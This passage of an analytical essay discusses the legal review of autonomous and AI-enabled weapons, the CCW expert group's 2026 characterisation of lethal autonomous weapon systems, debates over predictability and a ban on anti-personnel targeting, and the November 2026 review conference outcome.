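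In an invented example, testers showed the original model 1,000 civilian vehicles before approval, and it mistook five for tanks. Ten of the vehicles were carrying tyres, and it classified all ten correctly. The reviewer approved the weapon for open country. After the enemy's trick, the model finds only 40% of the disguised tanks, so engineers retrain it on pictures of them, and it then finds 85%. They repeat the civilian test and again count five mistakes in 1,000.

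Three of the five mistakes are now among the ten vehicles carrying tyres, so the update is less harmless than it looks. The model has partly learned to treat tyres as a sign of a tank. Many farmers use old tyres to weigh down the covers on animal feed. In a district where one civilian vehicle in five carries tyres, the error rate would be about 6%, twelve times the rate the reviewer accepted.

The published standards differ slightly. The ICRC would review any weapon modified after approval, and would also want a new review when new evidence about its performance emerges. On that view, a review may have been due as soon as the army learned that tyres fooled the sensors. Buchan requires a new review only for a "material change". Giving software that guards a state's own network the ability to strike back inside the enemy's would qualify, but making a drone lighter and more fuel-efficient would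 not. In Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano take a similar rule from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, under which minor changes that do not alter the operational effects need no new review.

Buchan offers his test as an alternative to reviewing AI continuously throughout its life, the approach that Australia's official guide and a 2023 article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders favour. For a retrained model, the two approaches are closer than he suggests. An engineer can see that a drone is lighter, but can't see whether retraining has changed which civilians are at risk. Somebody has to test each version to find out whether the change is material, and that testing is much of the work of a review.

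So the retrained model does need a new review, because its mistakes now affect different people in a setting the reviewer had approved. But not every update has to wait for a committee. The original approval could set limits in advance, such as the same types of target, the same terrain and no more mistakes than before on a fixed set of difficult civilian vehicles. An update that met these limits could go straight into service, and one that didn't would go back to the lawyers. The weakness of this arrangement is that somebody has to think of adding new cases to the fixed set, such as farm trailers full of tyres, as soon as the enemy makes them relevant.

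In *The Weapon That Changes After You Field It*, Pump Court Chambers warns developers that delay is a real problem, since each meaningful update may reopen the legal assessment. A model that keeps learning in the field raises a harder problem, because it has no release date on which anyone could test it. A cautious reviewer would probably approve it only with learning switched off or tightly confined.

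### The 2024 series and the expert meetings

Liivoja has spent much of his effort getting states to compare how they handle such problems. In March 2024 he and Sean Watts, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, introduced the *AWS Legal Review Series* on Articles of War, the academy's law-of-war blog. The series followed up a meeting of experts that Australia's defence department had held in Sydney a year earlier. In the series, Damian Copeland, an Australian colonel, argued for a "functional approach", in which the reviewer examines each function of a system and asks whether international law regulates it. The other contributors wrote about the Netherlands' experience with openness and the place of non-legal considerations in a review.

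Liivoja's own contribution, *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* in Articles of War, discusses the politics of legal reviews. States that wanted a ban on AWS had distrusted reviews, partly because the keenest advocates of reviews opposed any new treaty. He thinks this suspicion was reasonable, but that states did not have to choose between reviews and new rules. A ban on unpredictable weapons, for example, would still require each state to determine whether a given weapon was predictable. He also criticises the ICRC, whose campaign for new limits on AWS had in his view overshadowed its role as guardian of the existing law.

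Liivoja suggests that better national reviews may turn out to be the first concrete result of the Geneva talks. Estonia and Finland had formalised their procedures, and France had issued new instructions. He admits he cannot show that the talks caused these changes.

Experts from eight states attended the second expert meeting in Sydney in April 2024, according to its report, *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024). The Australian government and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security convened the third meeting in Geneva on 10 and 11 March 2025. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Copeland and Liivoja, 2025) summarises the discussion there. The meeting aimed to improve state practice through voluntary sharing. Officials spent the first day explaining how their countries review weapons, especially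 autonomous and AI-enabled ones. Participants also discussed how the ICRC, civil society and academics were helping. Copeland, Liivoja, Goussac and three colleagues worked on recommendations in a separate guide to good practices.

The meetings have dealt with practical matters that treaty negotiators rarely reach. In 2023, for instance, several participants pointed out that commanders and their lawyers need to know the conditions for which a reviewer approved an AWS, so that they can tell when they have gone beyond those conditions. But a voluntary meeting mostly attracts governments that already take reviews seriously. The Information Portal on the Legal Review of Weapons, which Liivoja edits for the institute, can reach others. It hosts the Australian guide, among other material, so an official in a country without a review procedure can at least start from another country's.

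### Essential but insufficient

In *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Articles of War, 2025), Goussac and Liivoja advise states to review software if international law regulates what it does, instead of arguing about whether it is technically a "weapon". A finding that the normal use of a system is unlawful should override any advice in favour of using it. Even after a favourable finding, officials can still reject the system on ethical, strategic or technical grounds. States that speed up their purchasing should build reviews into the faster process from the start and plan how to get test data from industry.

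This advice would solve part of the retraining problem. Whether the latest version is "new" matters less if reviewers ask what the system does and whether the army can still use it lawfully. But the authors do not say how large a change has to be before a reviewer must look again, and in 2026 they still list this as an open question.

They returned to the subject in "Legal reviews as a governance tool for military Artificial Intelligence", a chapter for a 2026 Singapore volume, and in the July 2026 post on military AI, which summarises a further chapter. In the post, Goussac and Liivoja call reviews "essential" but "insufficient". Reviews are essential because the law requires them and because no international inspectors verify military AI as they do chemical weapons. They are insufficient partly because of the technical difficulties, which better methods can reduce, but more fundamentally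 because a reviewer can only apply existing rules. States need to settle together how much human involvement the law should require and which uses of AI should be off limits.

Liivoja's conclusion is close to that of the procedure's critics. Article 36, a campaign group named after the provision, has argued that national reviews are not enough to deal with autonomous weapons because states may interpret the law narrowly and reach inconsistent results. It concludes that states must agree on international rules. Goussac and Liivoja agree that reviews cannot produce a common interpretation, but they do not say in the post whether the missing standards should be set by treaty.

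Critics also object that few states conduct reviews. SIPRI's 2017 compendium of procedures covered nine countries, all of them Western. Buchan cites a 2019 figure of fewer than 20 states, which misses any that have started since, but even twice that number would be under a quarter of the Protocol's members. The portal and the expert meetings are a sensible but slow response to this problem.

Secrecy is harder to answer. Goussac and Liivoja accept that states have legitimate reasons to withhold results, and ask them to disclose how they conduct reviews, at what stages and against which standards. This would help other governments copy good methods. It would do much less to build confidence, because a state can publish an excellent procedure and then approve every weapon. Governments could also, for example, publish how many systems they reviewed each year and how many they rejected or restricted,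 without revealing any secrets about a weapon.

Liivoja's strongest reply to those who would prefer a treaty is that a treaty would have little effect without effective reviews in each country. This is convincing for rules that involve matters of degree, such as a requirement of predictability or human control, but less so for a flat ban. He himself writes that an anti-personnel mine is easy to recognise and that even rudimentary legal advice might be enough to keep a state within the law. A simple prohibition, for instance on autonomous weapons designed to attack people, would be easier to apply than the flexible standards he examines, both for reviewers and for the many states that have none.

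## Liivoja and the Geneva talks on new rules for autonomous weapons

States have been discussing in Geneva since 2014 whether to adopt such a prohibition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty from 1980. Its rules are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each state chooses which protocols to join. The member states meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done the detailed work on autonomous weapons. Despite its name, it consists of government delegations. The ICRC and campaign groups may speak there but have no part in decisions.

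Both bodies work by consensus, so any one member can block a proposal, including a great power, as Creutz (2026) points out in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*. In return, the major military powers take part in the talks. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW. When its members could agree only on tighter limits for landmines in 1996, other governments negotiated a full ban in a separate treaty, which none of those five countries has joined.

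### Why agreement was hard

Liivoja wrote about the slow pace of the talks in a 2018 article, *Why it's so hard to reach an international agreement on killer robots*. He later returned to the problem with Natalia Jevglevskaja in *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems*, which gives two main reasons for the slow progress. States had not settled what they were talking about, and they discussed the risks of autonomy far more than its benefits.

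Arms control treaties usually deal with a type of weapon, defined by its effects or technical features, but the GGE was dealing with functions that any weapon might have. In 2018 China described a machine that learns by itself and develops beyond human expectations. Others saw autonomy as a matter of degree, which would also include loitering munitions and the close-in weapons that have defended ships for decades. Banning only the machine China described would affect few weapons that armies already own. If the ban covered the wider group, many warships would be left exposed to missiles.

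Jevglevskaja and Liivoja complain that the GGE's reports listed dangers such as unlawful harm, hacking and a lower threshold for using force, but hardly mentioned the benefits of greater accuracy or munitions that destroy themselves. They blame politics for this, because many people saw any talk of benefits as a way to legitimise the weapons. They want states to weigh risks and benefits together, and suggest that using an AWS might sometimes be "not only permissible, but also legally or ethically obligatory".

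Their historical comparisons do little to support their argument. They recall that some people once defended chemical weapons as more humane than the alternatives, and that the United States made a humanitarian case for cluster munitions in 2006. Nearly every state has since renounced chemical weapons and more than 100 have renounced cluster munitions, so delegates had some reason to be wary when they heard the argument again. The authors also think that existing weapons with limited autonomy allow some projections about the benefits, but those weapons also provide evidence about the harms, to which the deaths in Zaporizhzhia have added.

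### The case for banning weapons that target people

The argument from benefits is stronger against a ban on all autonomous weapon systems than against a narrower ban on those that target people. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, urged states to revisit the narrower ban, which the ICRC has recommended since 2021.

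Part of the case is the moral view that nobody should die because a sensor matched them to a profile when no person had decided to attack them. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called the targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed". But the argument leaves a problem unresolved, because the narrower ban would still allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank and kill its crew.

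The legal case avoids this difficulty. A sensor can recognise a warship by its shape or a radar by its signal, and a warship rarely stops being a lawful target from one minute to the next. But a person's legal protection can depend on what they are doing, and soldiers who are surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, may look much the same on camera as soldiers who are about to shoot.

Most of the benefits that Jevglevskaja and Liivoja list would remain under such a ban. A munition that seeks out radars could still be accurate and destroy itself if it found none. Their best reply would be the roboticist Ronald Arkin's long-standing argument that a machine has no fear for its own life, so it could hold its fire until it was sure, whereas a frightened 19-year-old soldier might not. But that depends on how armies choose to program such machines, and the company that tested drones near Bakhmut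 set them to attack whatever they found.

### The September 2026 report

States made some progress on the definition in 2026. Three years earlier, they had told the GGE to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An "instrument" can be anything from a binding protocol to a political declaration. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, developed a "rolling text" and revised it between sessions. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that this draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries took that position.

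The group's last session opened on 31 August 2026, four days after Liivoja published the article *Crunch time for the discussion about autonomous weapons*. On the final day, 4 September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian objections had put agreement in doubt. The group nevertheless adopted its report that day.

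Paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Liivoja examined this characterisation in *Words (don't come easy)*, published on the blog Opinio Juris on 5 October. On the same day, he and four co-authors, among them Dorsey and Goussac, introduced the blog's symposium on the talks, titled "The end of the beginning". Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, published a critique on EJIL: Talk! eight days later, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

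Sari objects first to the words "operating together". The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required a "functionally integrated combination", which Sari reads as covering only parts the weapon needs to work. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. The chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it. It may be impossible to tell in advance which combination will make up the weapon system.

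The looser wording has an advantage that Sari does not discuss. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the negotiations, recorded at informal talks in January 2026 that the chair had put "identify" back beside "select and engage". Some delegations feared this would narrow the text. A state could have argued, for instance, that its drone was not autonomous because separate software had already identified the targets. That argument fails if the drone and the software count as one combination whenever they operate together.

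The word "capable" widens the text further. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, shortly before the report's adoption the chair read out the group's understanding that the test is a system's capability. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. This largely settles the dispute that Jevglevskaja and Liivoja described, in favour of the broader view. A ship's close-in gun is meant to shoot down missiles, which carry nobody, but it falls within paragraph 25 if it can also fire on a crewed aircraft without an operator's intervention. A weapon with an autonomous mode also falls within the paragraph, even if its owner promises never to use that mode.

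Sari worries that, read literally, the paragraph could cover a single sensor merely because it can contribute to targeting, and that states might then have to subject it to legal review. This reading seems strained, since the combination has to be capable of engaging a target and a sensor alone cannot do that. His concern about networks is harder to dismiss, because a reviewer cannot test a combination that first comes together during a battle. Goussac and Liivoja advise reviewing software according to what it does, whatever its label. That would make the boundary matter less, but it would not settle which combinations to test.

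The text also distinguishes targets chosen by people from those chosen by the machine. The chair reads a "specific group of targets" as one determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular enemy formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system selects among them, it is a lethal autonomous weapon system. The munition searching 100 square kilometres for any air-defence radar would therefore qualify, as would the drones near Bakhmut. The drone in Zaporizhzhia might not, because its operators may have selected those particular propane tanks. New rules based on paragraph 25 could therefore fail to cover one of the cases that campaigners cite most.

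In the December draft, the chair's team replaced "death" with "loss of life" and deleted a passage defining "lethal". Liivoja's research group had long avoided the word "lethal", noting in the University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* that those who use it generally do not explain it. IHL also protects civilians from injury and their homes from destruction, so a characterisation limited to lethal weapons would exclude a machine that could only wound people, for no good reason. Few real weapons would be excluded this way, because almost anything that can destroy a house can kill the people inside.

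The ICRC was more positive than Sari. In a paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) called the July version of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and warned states against narrowing it. According to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the chair proposed further changes on the session's first day, so the ICRC's praise may not apply to the final wording.

It is less clear how much the states agreed on. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated before the adoption that "must" in the text reflects only the obligations each state already has. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said that accepting the text did not mean accepting these duties as customary law. It also insisted that references to human control set no new legal standard, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. By contrast, the campaign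 group Human Rights Watch argues in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understates the progress made but is a sufficient basis for negotiating such a treaty.

### What "predictable" should mean

The GGE repeatedly considered requiring AWS to be "adequately predictable" but never agreed to do so. Liivoja examines the idea in *Predictability in the governance of autonomous weapon systems*, a 2026 article in the *Australian Army Journal*. Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) summarizes the article's argument.

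He surveys several conceptions of predictability, including the distinction between technical and operational predictability. A 2020 report from the UN's disarmament research institute calls a system technically predictable if it performs a task as well as it did in tests, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions. The munition that searches for radars could be technically predictable, with a steady error rate of 1 in 100, even if its user could not foresee which radar it would attack or when. The problem with machine learning that Castellanos-Jankiewicz raises mainly concerns operational predictability.

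Liivoja traces how the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) turned "predictability" from an engineer's description of how a system behaves into a possible legal standard. If every autonomous weapon system must be adequately predictable, as diplomats have proposed, somebody has to decide how much predictability is enough, and for whom. National policies on military AI largely avoid the term.

He finds two arguments for such a standard. It has a basis in existing IHL, since nobody can judge whether an attack will be proportionate without some idea of what the weapon will do. It can also be assessed technically, so a state could use test results to support a claim of compliance.

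He raises four difficulties with this. First, the term is open-ended, and adding "adequately" does little to clarify it. Second, criteria are hard to set in advance because the tolerable error rate depends on the setting. Third, armies benefit from being unpredictable to the enemy. A drone that always approaches in the same way is easy to shoot down. A weapon can in principle surprise the enemy without surprising its user, but varying its behaviour makes it harder to test. Fourth, predictability is hard to separate from reliability, traceability and explainability. A shell that fails once in ten shots is unreliable, but its failure rate is predictable. A neural network may behave very consistently even if nobody can explain why.

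Liivoja concludes that any future instrument should spell out what predictability requires. He is right, as the anti-personnel mine shows. It is among the most predictable weapons ever made, because it explodes when somebody steps on it, but its user does not know who that will be. A useful rule would need to specify what the user must be able to foresee, such as the kinds of object the weapon will attack in a given area and period, and how often it will make mistakes there.

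The need for consensus makes that advice hard to follow. Vague words often get through negotiations because each government can read its own meaning into them, while detail gives governments more to object to. In this case even the vague version failed, perhaps because states could not tell what they would be promising, so greater precision might hurt the chances of agreement less than usual. Liivoja's criticism also applies to his own earlier work with colleagues, which required commanders to be "reasonably confident" about how an AWS will operate. That standard is just as open-ended.

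### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's review conference had to decide what to do with the GGE's text. Campaigners wanted a mandate to negotiate a new protocol, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) had reminded states beforehand that they would have another procedural option if consensus failed. Negotiations continued into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, when the conference ended.

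*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), which draws on Swiss press and government accounts, reports that the 128 member states agreed on a mandate to begin drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but not on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Nearly 100 countries had favoured negotiating a binding ban, and the United States was among those opposed. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed the outcome as a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots and other groups were disappointed by what they saw as the lowest common denominator.

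Both reactions are understandable. States had spent three years formulating elements and may now draft the instrument, which is more than many observers expected in September. But the decision, like the 2023 mandate, leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and any member can still block the final text. Countries that want a ban could write one elsewhere, as countries did for landmines, though probably without the states furthest ahead in building these weapons. If they stay in the Geneva talks, the drafters will have to decide whether to keep paragraph 25 unchanged and whether to bring back predictability, this time with a definition.

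### Guidance for governments

Each government will have to implement any new rules that come out of the talks domestically. Liivoja, Lauren Sanders and Penny Saultry wrote the *Implementation guide for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, which the United Nations published in 2025, according to Liivoja's University of Queensland profile. The existing protocols already require considerable domestic work. The amended protocol on mines, for example, requires states to issue instructions to their armed forces and to provide criminal penalties for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules.

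Also in 2025, Liivoja wrote a policy note, *Principles of responsible military artificial intelligence and applicable international law*, for the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body based in The Hague. Governments and alliances have adopted many legally non-binding lists of such principles. NATO's 2021 list, for instance, includes lawfulness, which only restates its members' existing legal obligations, and traceability, which calls for records of how a system reached its result. IHL does not expressly require such records.
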